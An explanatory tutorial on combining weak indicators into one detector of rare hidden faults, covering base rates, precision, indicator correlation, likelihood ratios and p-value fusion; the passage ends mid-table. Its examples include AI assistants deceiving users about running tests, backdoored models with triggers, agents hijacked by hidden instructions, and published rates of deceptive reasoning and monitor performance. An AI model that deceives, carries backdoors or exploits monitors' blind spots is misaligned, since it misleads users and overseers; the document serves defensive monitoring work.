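# Combining weak indicators into one detector of rare hidden faults

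## Rare faults, weak indicators and the four outcomes of a test

A hidden fault is a defect that ordinary use does not reveal. An image classifier may name every road sign correctly but misread one that has a small coloured patch on it. An AI assistant may work honestly through thousands of sessions, then tell a user that the tests passed when it never ran them. Engineers therefore look for side effects of the fault, such as odd statistics in a model's weights or an unusual sequence of actions. Most of these side effects also occur, somewhat less often, when nothing is wrong.

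Screening is the usual response. Engineers run a cheap test on every case and send the suspicious few to a slower, more reliable examination, much as a positive mammogram leads to a biopsy. If no single measurement is good enough to serve as the test, they can combine several weak ones into one number and test that. How well this works depends on how clearly the measurements separate faulty cases from healthy ones and on how rare the faults are.

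### What counts as one case

Counting faults first requires choosing the unit to count. For AI systems, the choice is mostly between a whole model and a single session.

When the fault is in the weights, the natural unit to test is the whole model. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when given a particular input, called the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme to detect trojans in finished models, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In some of the programme's test models, a coloured polygon on a traffic sign of one class made the classifier mislabel the sign, but the same polygon had no effect on signs of any other class. In a language model, a trigger phrase caused a correct answer to drift into an advertisement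 for a fictional product. Such models pass ordinary accuracy tests because the test data do not contain the trigger. The screener must decide whether each model contains a trojan. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, sets a harder task by scoring each defence on whether it recovers the planted trigger.

The session is a suitable unit to test when a fault comes and goes. The same assistant can deceive one user and be honest with the next, and a single verdict on the whole model would hide that difference. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study a related fault in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent starts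 working for the attacker. The paper's detectors score the record of each session once, after the session ends, and an alert sends the session to an analyst.

Confusing the false-alarm rate per step with the rate per session leads to wrong estimates. Suppose a monitor checks every step of a 20-step session and wrongly flags 1% of healthy steps. If those errors are independent, it flags at least one step in 18% of healthy sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge an agent's actions one by one. It flags a session when any step looks wrong, and with an open Llama model it flagged 22% of the sessions that no attacker had hijacked.

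The fault must be defined as carefully as the unit. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these much like planted ones. The counts below are meaningful only once someone has decided whether to classify such a model as faulty or healthy.

### One indicator and a million sessions

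An indicator is any measurement that tends to be higher in faulty cases than in healthy ones, so a high value does not prove a fault. In the TrojAI programme, one plausible sign of a trojan was a small image patch that reliably made the classifier go wrong. But badly trained models also go wrong, and attackers can craft misleading patches for models that carry no trojan. False positives remained a major issue throughout the programme, and the competing teams had to build filters to remove them.

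A detector turns its measurements into a score, one number per case, where higher means more suspicious. With a single indicator, the score is the reading itself; a fused detector computes it from several indicators. Either way, the operator picks a threshold, and every case that scores above it raises an alarm.

A hypothetical AI service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, and its assistant deceives the user in 100 of them. The operator has one indicator. In healthy sessions, its readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In faulty sessions, the curve has the same width but a mean of 1. The separation, written *d*, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so here *d* = 1. The curves overlap heavily, and about one faulty session in six has a reading below the healthy average.

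Now the operator decides to put up with alarms on 1% of healthy sessions. On the healthy curve, 1% of the area lies above 2.33, so the threshold goes there. Measured from the mean of the faulty curve, the same point is only 1.33 standard deviations up, and 9.2% of the faulty sessions lie beyond it. On an average day the result looks like this:

| | Faulty sessions | Healthy sessions | All sessions |
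|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 9 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,008 |
| **No alarm** | 91 (false negatives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,992 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

These are the four possible outcomes of any yes-or-no test. Each standard rate is one count in the table divided by another, and it is important to check which count is the denominator.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
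|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of all screened cases that are faulty | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of faulty cases that raise an alarm | 9 / 100 = 9% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of healthy cases that raise an alarm | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of alarms that are real faults | 9 / 10,008 = 0.09% |

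A 1% false alarm rate means that 1% of healthy sessions trigger an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false. This example has nearly a million healthy sessions, and 99.9% of its alarms are false. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend more than 800 hours on one day's output and find nine deceptions.

Recall and the false alarm rate are each calculated from one column of the table of outcomes. Neither would change if deception became ten times as common, as long as the kinds of faulty and healthy session stayed the same. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both faulty and healthy sessions, so it changes with the base rate, by Bayes' rule. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical 100,000 interactions, of which one in a thousand is an attack. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99.9% of benign interactions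 alone would stop 90 attacks and interrupt about 100 innocent users, giving a precision of 47.4%. Changing only the base rate can change the precision of the same defence by more than a factor of ten. Since operators rarely know their base rate precisely, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

The false alarm rate does depend on which healthy cases are in the test set. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are healthy cases that resemble faulty ones. A test set full of hard negatives will therefore give a higher false alarm rate than everyday traffic would, and a test set with none will give a lower one.

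Published precision figures deserve some suspicion for the same reasons. AEI, an American think tank, reports from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model showed deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses, and that the company's monitor for such reasoning had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. That precision is far above 0.09%, but if it was measured on responses of which 4.8% were deceptive, the monitor's false alarm rate was about 1%, the same as in the running example. At the same rates, on a stream with 100 faults in a million, the monitor would still catch 84 of them, but its precision would fall below 1%.

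### Where the base rate comes from

The rate of one fault in 10,000 is an assumed round number. Test sets are little help in checking it, because the people who build them need to include enough faults to count. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI evaluators generated contained trojans. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent sessions and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the eleven evaluations tested the effect of varying that share.

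Deception benchmarks report rates that are just as high. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests seven models on 120 software-engineering tasks designed to test for deception, in Chinese and English. On average, the models deceived in 49.88% of responses to active-deception tasks and 64.29% of responses to passive-deception tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in only 3.33% of the active tasks and none of the passive ones, while GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of the active tasks and 44% of the passive ones. Because the rate varies so much with the model and the type of task, it cannot be used as an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

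Evidence from real use is more limited and suggests the opposite. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. Even assuming only 10 million trajectories, that is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories.

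The alert count differs from the number of faults because some of the thousand alerts were staged and the count leaves out any fault the monitor missed. Still, the figure suggests that the base rate in the running example is not absurdly low for moderately serious faults, and that rate may be too high for the gravest ones. The figure is lower than the 4.8% for o3 at least partly because it counts only conversations bad enough to escalate, while the o3 figure counts any response with deceptive reasoning. An operator can lower the base rate a hundredfold on the same sessions by tightening the definition of a fault.

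### Why combining indicators solves only half of this

The table of outcomes shows two separate problems. The first is that the indicator is weak, so it misses 91 of the 100 faults. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90 of them would raise alarms on 61% of all healthy sessions, about 611,000 a day. The second is that the fault is rare. Even a test that caught all 100 faults, with the same 1% false alarm rate, would have a precision of only 1%, because 100 of its 10,099 alarms would be real.

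Combining weak indicators can make faults easier to detect. Each indicator's reading varies by chance from session to session. If these variations are unrelated across indicators, they partly cancel in an average, while the shift due to the fault remains. Averaging four independent indicators like the one above keeps the gap between the means at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to one half, so the separation doubles to *d* = 2. At a 1% false alarm rate, the combined detector catches 37 faults, compared with 9 for the single indicator.

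The average of four also raises 9,999 false alarms, as many as before, because the operator fixed that number when choosing the threshold. But it separates faulty sessions from healthy ones better, so the operator can use a stricter threshold. Suppose the operator raises it until only one healthy session in 10,000 sets off an alarm, which makes 100 false alarms a day. The single indicator would then catch a fault about once every three days, and about one in 300 of its alarms would be real. The average of four would catch about four faults a day, and roughly one alarm in 25 would be real. That is a large improvement, but it still misses about 96 faults out of 100. Most alarms are also still false, because healthy sessions outnumber faulty ones by 9,999 to 1 and averaging doesn't change that ratio.

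Real detectors show the same pattern, though less clearly. Abbasi and colleagues first built a detector from ten behavioural features, including session length, the variety of tools used and the share of actions that write or change something. Its AUC, the probability that a random faulty case scores above a random healthy one, was 0.830. Adding counts of which tools the agent had called raised the AUC to 0.879. With 2% of sessions hijacked, precision rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which still means about twelve false alerts for every true one. The combined detector had a recall of 77% and a false alarm rate of 19%, so at the running example's base rate it would catch 77 faults and raise about 192,000 false alarms a day.

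A neural network that used the order of the tool calls as well as the same ten features did much better, with a precision of 24% at the 2% attack rate. The choice of inputs to combine therefore matters a great deal. But if one session in 10,000 had a fault, even this detector would raise about 45,000 false alarms a day while catching 68 faults.

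## Choosing indicators that fail in different ways

Averaging four weak indicators doubled the separation in the example of the million sessions, but only because their chance variations were unrelated. This is rarely true of real indicators. Suppose the operator counts the assistant's apologies, repeated tool calls and changes of plan. All three counts rise in long sessions, so a long but honest session looks suspicious on all three, and averaging them does not remove the error. An indicator is useful for the information it adds to the others, so a fourth count that also rose with length would help little, however well it did when tested alone.

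### What an indicator adds beyond the others

Statisticians can calculate this exactly in one tidy case. Suppose the readings follow a multivariate normal distribution, meaning bell curves whose variations may be correlated. Let **m** be the list of differences between the faulty and healthy means, one per indicator. Let **S** be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each indicator varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If **S** is the same for healthy and faulty sessions, the best attainable separation is given by

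*d*² = **m**ᵀ **S**⁻¹ **m**

A weighted sum of the readings reaches this value. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, explain that under these conditions the best weighted sum beats every other combination, including nonlinear ones. The separation also fixes the AUC:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random scores, one from each class, and the difference between them has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2.

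With only two indicators, A and B, the formula is easier to read. Write *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> for their separate strengths and ρ for the correlation between them within each class. Then

*d*² = *d*<sub>A</sub>² + (*d*<sub>B</sub> − ρ*d*<sub>A</sub>)² / (1 − ρ²)

The product ρ*d*<sub>A</sub> is the shift that B would show from its correlation with A alone. B improves detection only to the extent that its actual shift is larger or smaller than this. The table applies the formula to several sets of indicators. Its last column uses the running example of 100 faulty sessions a day.

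| Indicators | *d* | AUC | Faults caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with *d* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 9 |
| Three with *d* = 1, uncorrelated | 1.73 | 0.890 | 28 |
| Three with *d* = 1, every pair correlated 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.807 | 14 |
| Any number with *d* = 1, every pair correlated 0.5 (upper limit) | 1.41 | 0.841 | 18 |
| One with *d* = 1 and one with *d* = 0.5, correlated 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 9 |
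| One with *d* = 1 and one with *d* = 0, correlated 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.793 | 12 |

The limit is 0.841 because a correlation of 0.5 means that the indicators share half their variance. Averaging reduces the half that is unique to each indicator but not the shared half. Two uncorrelated indicators of the same strength already reach 0.841, so one new source of information can help more than a hundred variations on an old one.

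The indicator with *d* = 0.5 adds nothing to the stronger indicator, because its shift of 0.5 is exactly what the correlation between them predicts. Most selection procedures would still accept it, since its AUC alone is 0.638. Weighting the two equally would lower the AUC from 0.760 to 0.730.

A measurement with *d* = 0 is not an indicator under the definition used so far, but it can improve a detector by cancelling noise. Suppose faulty sessions contain more apologies than healthy ones of the same length, and that length itself is no different in the two groups. Length then explains part of the variation in apologies that has nothing to do with deception. Subtracting half the length reading from the apology reading, with both in standard deviations, leaves the gap between the means at 1 and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.75. The AUC rises to 0.793, the same as if the second indicator had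 *d* = 1 and the same correlation. SISCR (2017), a summer institute in biostatistics, teaches in its course slides that a marker with no predictive capacity by itself can still have incremental value. The improvement depends on the weights, since a plain average of apologies and length would have an AUC of only 0.658.

Medical researchers have seen these effects when combining blood markers and other test results. In *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) proved that, for normally distributed data, zero correlation is often detrimental and negative correlation helps when both markers point towards disease. Two indicators, each with *d* = 1, and a correlation of −0.5 would together reach *d* = 2, the same as four uncorrelated ones. Negatively correlated pairs are hard to find because most things that raise one symptom also raise the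 others.

Gains on realistic data are smaller. *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* describes a simulation based on 8,491 people whose records contributed to the Framingham heart-disease risk score, which had an AUC of about 0.8. An extra marker raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.024 if it was positively correlated with the existing risk factors, by 0.003 to 0.051 if uncorrelated, and by 0.026 to 0.101 if negatively correlated. In simulations mentioned in *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a study of stomach-emptying scans, the potential gain also diminished once correlations reached 0.7.

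*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* seems to contradict all this, because in its simulations the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between predictors went from −0.2 to 0.4. But the simulations held the adjusted effects constant, meaning the effect of each predictor after a model has accounted for the others. Under that condition, raising the correlation makes each predictor stronger on its own, because it also reflects part of the others' effects. When an operator has measured each indicator alone, the individual strengths are fixed instead, and a moderate positive correlation usually means the indicators carry some of the same information.

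### When correlation differs between healthy and faulty cases

The formula assumes that indicators vary together in the same way in both classes, but sometimes the fault itself breaks this correlation. For the assistant that claims to have run tests, one indicator could be the number of tests it reports in a session, and another the number that appear in the log. The two numbers nearly match in honest sessions but may not in deceptive ones.

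For example, suppose that each number, in standard units, has the same bell curve in both classes, but the correlation between the two numbers is 0.9 in honest sessions and 0 in deceptive ones. Neither number can separate the classes alone, and no weighted sum of the two has an AUC above 0.5. But an alarm based on the size of the gap between them, set to a 1% false alarm rate, would catch about 42 of the 100 deceptive sessions, which is more than the average of four independent indicators with *d* = 1 would catch.

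The best combination is therefore not always a weighted sum. Meisner and colleagues point out that it is nonlinear whenever the two covariance matrices differ, even if one is a multiple of the other. An operator can often avoid a complicated model by computing the mismatch first and using it as a separate indicator.

This also changes how to search for indicators. In *When does combining markers improve classification performance*, Bansal and Pepe (2013) describe the usual rule as looking for new markers that perform well alone and are preferably uncorrelated with the existing one. The reported and logged test counts would fail both parts of that rule. In the working-paper version of the study, Bansal and Pepe (2011) propose a broader search, partly because of cases where a marker is highly correlated with the standard one in only one class. They found that such a search can be fruitful but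 needs many subjects. With many candidate pairs and few known faults, some pairs will look complementary by chance.

### Checks to run before fusing

Before combining indicators, the operator should calculate their correlations separately for healthy and faulty cases, because mixing the classes gives a misleading figure. Two indicators with *d* = 1 that are independent within each class show a correlation of 0.2 in a test set that is half faulty, because both are higher in the faulty half. In live traffic with one fault per 10,000 sessions, the mixed correlation is nearly the same as the correlation among healthy sessions and contains almost no information about faulty ones.

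The correlation between indicators among faulty cases is much harder to estimate. If 20 known faults show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the new indicator could be a valuable addition or a near-duplicate. Healthy sessions are plentiful, so the operator can estimate the correlation among them well, provided the sample includes enough hard negatives.

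Correlation coefficients summarise the whole range of readings, but an operator acts only on those above a threshold, so overlaps are worth counting directly. Suppose two detectors each miss 40 of 100 faults. If their misses were independent, they would share about 16 of them; if they missed exactly the same faults, they would share all 40. False alarms are worth counting in the same way, because two detectors may miss different faults and still flag the same fault-free sessions. If each indicator catches only a few faults, as in the running example, shared catches are more informative than shared misses. Two independent indicators that each catch 9 faults in 100 would share about one catch.

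The last check is to remove each indicator in turn, recalculate the weights for the rest, and measure how much performance drops on cases not used to set the weights. If two indicators are almost identical, removing either one alone barely reduces performance, so an operator who drops both on that evidence loses everything they contributed. The safe procedure is to remove one and recalculate before considering the next. The check should also include removing related indicators as a group.

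*Testing the incremental predictive accuracy of new markers* (2013) warns strongly against the common shortcut of fitting a regression with and without a new indicator and testing the difference between the two ROC curves. This test is badly biased when one model contains the other. The analyst can instead test whether the new indicator's weight differs from zero, and report the change in AUC on fresh data to show how much the indicator helps.

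### Combining detectors of AI errors

Most direct evidence on combining detectors of AI errors concerns hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements by a model. They are far more common than the faults in the running example, so researchers can study them with a few hundred labelled answers. Combining detectors has had mixed results.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, they combined four of their own methods:

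- a classifier trained on the difference between a response and a deliberately corrupted copy
- a predictor of how much the meaning of the model's answers would vary over ten attempts
- DRIFT, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) of how the activations change from layer to layer
- a probe that compares the activations just before and just after the answer

A logistic regression set the weights. The table gives the AUC of the combination, of the best single method whose performance isn't explained by flaws in the data, and of a control that measures only how similar a hallucinated answer is to the reference answer, without using the model's internals.

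| Collection | Best single method | Four combined | Text similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.963 | 0.994 | 0.98 |
| MedHallu | 0.548 | 0.979 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.729 | 0.698 | 0.69 |
| Legal | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth | 0.571 | 0.509 | – |
| HaluBench | 0.915 | 0.956 | 0.77 |

The MedHallu row is weak evidence that combining detectors helps. In the first four collections, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. The probe that reads activations around the answer scored a perfect 1.00 on MedHallu for this reason, and the combination's advantage came from that probe. HaluEval has the same flaw. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu let the model write its own answers to HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62.

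On TruthfulQA and RAGTruth, where wording helps less or not at all, the combination did worse than the best single method. On HaluBench, it beat DRIFT by 0.041, but the before-and-after probe alone scored 0.966, higher than all four together. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the quality of the signals limits performance, not the way they are combined.

In principle, an extra indicator cannot lower the best attainable separation, because its weight can be set to zero, so the losses must come from estimating the weights. On RAGTruth, the four methods had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.57, so the regression had little signal to fit, and it had only 400 training answers. On TruthfulQA, it needed about 326 training examples to match the best single method, whose performance had levelled off at 130.

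The RAGTruth result is less decisive than it looks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their main table gives 0.78 for a method based on how much activations vary over ten attempts. They combined four other methods and left this one out, so if the 0.78 is right, the combination lacked the only strong method.

Majority votes similarly failed to beat the best single model in a test on real conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) drew 400 dialogues from a public archive of real chats, giving 800 question-answer pairs. Human annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. Six open language models then judged every pair, using the same instructions and no examples. The best was Qwen3 32B, with an F1 score of 63.9 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,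 here out of 100). Two majority votes among three models scored 62.7 and 61.2, and a vote among five scored 58.9.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes, although they do not measure the overlap. Their published precision and recall figures allow a rough check. The best vote combined Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrongly flagged 94, 155 and 103 of the 549 sound answers. If those errors had been independent, at least two of the three models would have wrongly flagged the same answer about 63 times, but the vote flagged 110 sound answers. It caught 165 real hallucinations, close to the 170 or so expected if the errors had been independent. The models' shared errors were therefore mostly false alarms. With independent errors, the vote would have had an F1 of about 70 and beaten every individual model.

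Some of those shared false alarms may be real problems that the annotators missed. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and a single annotator labelled half of the dialogues. But it is still reasonable to suspect shared blind spots whenever the judges are similar language models reading the same text. Shared blind spots also appear in the MOOD benchmark, which has a correlated ensemble of guard models (language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe).

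Combining signals worked better for image captions. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that are not there. These invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so a word's position is a good indicator by itself. The researchers started with position and added seven other signals in groups. They used logistic regression to set the weights on captions for 5,000 images, then tested them on captions for another 5,000.

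They measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores the base rate on this measure, which was 0.23 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the captioning models.

| Signals in the detector | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| + attention paid to the image and to earlier words | 0.53 |
| + similarity between the word and the image inside the model | 0.61 |
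| + how well the image alone predicts the object | 0.66 |
| + uncertainty in the model's output probabilities | 0.71 |

Alone, the two attention signals scored 0.49 and 0.51, while the two output probability measures scored 0.45 each. But adding the attention signals to position raised the score by only 0.02, because they largely duplicated position. Adding the probability measures to all the other signals raised it by 0.05. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, so that the same word came earlier, both attention signals fell. Position alone accounted for 93% of the fall in one and 98% in the other. The output probabilities correlated little with position or most of the other signals.

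These figures depend on the order in which the groups were added. Only the last gain, from the output probabilities, measures what a group adds beyond all the others. If similarity had been added before attention, its gain might have been larger or smaller than 0.08. The results also vary between models. On Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, attention was less closely tied to position and improved the detector substantially, while the output probabilities added less. An operator who replaces the underlying model should therefore repeat the checks, even if the indicators stay the same.

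Several differences could explain why this combination succeeded and the others did not. All eight caption signals came from one run of one model, so sharing a model does not by itself make indicators redundant. But the signals measured different things, such as a word's position, what the image supported and how uncertain the output was. The four methods in PARALLAX all used the same stored activations, and the chat judges all read the same text under the same instructions. The caption signals were also well above chance before they were combined, unlike most methods on RAGTruth. And the caption study had thousands of images for learning the weights, whereas a majority vote counts good and poor judges equally. Because the three studies differ in all these ways at once, we cannot tell from them how much each difference matters.

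Signals that complement each other on ordinary captions may fail together when the task changes. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, invented objects appeared much earlier in the captions. Word position lost its advantage, and the two attention signals fell to near chance. A combined detector that gave those three signals large weights would lose them all at once. An operator can check for this in advance by repeating the overlap counts on different kinds of task, especially tasks where a shortcut such as position no longer works.

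## Combining the indicators into one score

Each session now has a list of readings, which the detector has to combine into one number. A plain average can rank sessions worse than the best indicator does alone, as it did with apologies and session length. A best possible score exists in theory, but operators can rarely calculate it exactly, so the practical rules are different ways to approximate it with limited data.

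### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

The likelihood ratio of a set of readings is how many times more probable those readings are in a faulty case than in a healthy one. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that ranking cases by this ratio gives the highest possible recall at every false alarm rate, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

A small example shows why it holds. Indicator A fires in 40% of faulty sessions and 1% of healthy ones. Indicator B fires in 50% of faulty sessions and 5% of healthy ones. Within each class, the two fire independently. Among the running example's million sessions, the four possible combinations would occur this often:

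| Readings | Faulty sessions | Healthy sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 20 | 500 | 400 |
| Only A fires | 20 | 9,499 | 21 |
| Only B fires | 30 | 49,495 | 6.1 |
| Neither fires | 30 | 940,406 | 0.32 |

An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms should flag sessions from the top row down, because each lower row adds more false alarms per fault caught. Raising an alarm whenever B fires breaks this order, since it includes the row "only B" and skips the higher row "only A". That rule catches 50 faults and raises 49,995 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, the operator could catch 64 faults by flagging the top two rows and a random 81% of the "only B" sessions.

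The general proof follows the same reasoning:

1. Let the likelihood ratio rule flag every session whose ratio is above some number *c*. Compare it with any rival rule that raises no more false alarms.
2. Sessions that both rules flag, or that neither flags, make no difference to the comparison.
3. Sessions that only the likelihood ratio rule flags all have ratios above *c*. This group's share of all faulty sessions is therefore more than *c* times its share of all healthy sessions.
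4. Sessions that only the rival flags have ratios of *c* or less, so their share of all faulty sessions is at most *c* times their share of all healthy ones.
5. The rival raises no more false alarms, so the group that only it flags contains no more healthy sessions than the other group. By steps 3 and 4, it cannot contain more faulty sessions either.

The argument works for any *c*, so ranking sessions by the ratio is best at every threshold. The logarithm of the ratio and the probability that a session is faulty both give the same ranking. The base rate affects where to put the threshold but not the order of the sessions.

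The lemma requires the ratio for all the readings together. Ten indicators, each sorted into five levels, have almost ten million possible combinations, and an operator with 100 known faults cannot estimate how often each combination occurs in faulty sessions. Every practical rule therefore assumes something about how the readings are distributed.

### Multiplying the evidence

The simplest assumption is that the readings are independent within each class. The joint ratio is then the product of the separate ones. If three readings have ratios of 4, 3 and 0.5, their joint ratio is 6. In the running example, that raises the odds of a fault from 1:9,999 to only 6:9,999, a probability of about 0.06%. Making a fault more likely than not would take seven independent readings, each with a ratio of 4.

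In practice, detectors add the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the ratios. This method, known as naive Bayes, requires only an estimate of how each indicator behaves by itself, so it can work with relatively few known faults. It suits indicators from different sources, but it double-counts evidence that indicators share. If two indicators are copies of each other and each has a ratio of 4, the method gives a combined ratio of 16 when the true ratio is still 4, and sessions that score high on the duplicated indicator rank too high.

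For a bell-shaped reading *x* with a healthy mean of 0, a faulty mean of *d* and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, the log likelihood ratio is

*dx* − *d*² / 2

The second term is the same for every session, so the ranking depends only on *dx*. An indicator with twice the separation therefore gets twice the weight.

### Weighted sums for correlated readings

Correlation changes the weights. If the readings follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix **S** in both classes, the log likelihood ratio is still a weighted sum, and the weights are

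**w** = **S**⁻¹ **m**

where **m** is again the list of differences between the faulty and healthy means. For two indicators measured in standard deviations, the weights are in the proportion *d*<sub>A</sub> − ρ*d*<sub>B</sub> to *d*<sub>B</sub> − ρ*d*<sub>A</sub>. Suppose A has *d* = 1, B has *d* = 0.8 and their correlation is 0.5. The weights are then in the proportion 0.6 to 0.3, so B gets half the weight of A although it is 80% as strong. Operators can use this formula when the readings look roughly bell-shaped and they have enough faults to estimate the means. They can often estimate **S** from healthy sessions alone, provided the faults do not change it.

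If the faults do change the covariance matrix, the true log likelihood ratio also contains squares and products of the readings. Su and Liu showed in 1993 that the weighted sum with the highest AUC then has the weights (**S**<sub>healthy</sub> + **S**<sub>faulty</sub>)⁻¹ **m**. But these weights can be poor for screening. Suppose two uncorrelated indicators, A and B, each have a standard deviation of 1 in healthy sessions, and each shifts by 1 in faulty sessions. In faulty sessions, A's standard deviation stays at 1 while B's grows to 3.

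| Score | AUC | Faults caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.760 | 9 |
| B alone | 0.624 | 33 |
| Best weights for AUC (A counts five times as much as B) | 0.781 | 16 |
| B counts twice as much as A | 0.678 | 36 |

B's curve for faulty sessions is wide, with many sessions far above the threshold and just as many far below the healthy average. The low scores reduce B's AUC, but an operator who investigates only the top 1% never sees those sessions.

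Operators who know their false alarm rate in advance can search directly for the weights with the highest recall at that rate, as Meisner and colleagues propose. This method doesn't assume bell curves, but it needs plenty of data, because recall at a strict threshold depends on a few extreme cases, and changing a handful of them can change the weights a lot. Maximising the AUC gives more stable weights, since every pair of one faulty and one healthy case contributes to it, but it makes sense only if the weights that rank cases best overall also rank them well at the top.

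Logistic regression is a common middle option. It models the log odds of a fault as a constant plus a weighted sum of the readings, and it learns the weights from labelled cases. Combining the outputs of finished detectors with logistic regression, or any other learned rule, is known as stacking. Logistic regression adjusts for correlation between readings and does not require them to follow bell curves, but it assumes that the log likelihood ratio rises linearly with each reading. It is a sensible default for an operator with a few hundred known faults. The weighted sum takes little compute and is easy to inspect. The MOOD benchmark also combines its detectors with a weighted sum.

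The training set can contain a much larger share of faults than live traffic. The ranking still carries over to live traffic if the faulty and healthy cases are each representative, but the probabilities will be too high. If half the training cases are faulty and the live rate is one fault per 10,000 sessions, the operator must correct the probabilities by subtracting 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,999, from the log odds.

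### AND, OR and maximum rules

Yes-or-no indicators allow simpler rules. In the table of indicators A and B, an AND rule flags only the top row and catches 20 faults with 500 false alarms. An OR rule flags the top three rows and catches 70 faults with 59,494 false alarms. Both rules flag rows in order of likelihood ratio, so either can be right, depending on how many false alarms the operator can handle.

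As indicators are added, requiring any one to fire causes more false alarms, and requiring all of them to fire misses more faults. If ten independent indicators each have a false alarm rate of 1%, at least one will fire in 9.6% of healthy sessions. If each catches 80% of faults, all ten will fire in only 11% of faulty sessions. Requiring at least three of the ten to fire is a reasonable compromise, but any rule that only counts indicators ignores how far each reading was above its threshold.

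The maximum rule keeps that information by using the highest reading, in standard deviations, as the score. Whether it beats an average depends on the kind of fault. The table shows how many of 100 faults each rule would catch with four independent indicators, at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Effect of the fault | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all four readings by 1 | 37 | 13 |
| Raises one reading by 3 | 20 | 58 |

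An average works well when a fault shows up faintly in every indicator. If each kind of fault shows up in a different indicator, the maximum is better, because an average dilutes the one large reading with three that contain only noise.

### Combining readings without any known faults

When there are no labelled faults but plenty of healthy sessions, the operator can convert each reading into a p-value, the share of healthy sessions with a reading at least that high. A reading that only 1% of healthy sessions reach has a p-value of 0.01. This puts every indicator on the same scale. The number of healthy sessions limits how small a p-value can be, so 10,000 sessions cannot support one much below 0.0001.

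Fisher's method combines *k* p-values into

*X* = −2 (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>k</sub>)

If the readings are independent in healthy sessions, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, which converts it back into a single p-value. Stouffer's method first turns each p-value into the matching point on a bell curve, *z* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*), then adds these points and divides by √*k*. The result follows a standard bell curve. The two methods respond differently to the same evidence:

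| Four p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Smallest p-value, corrected for four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
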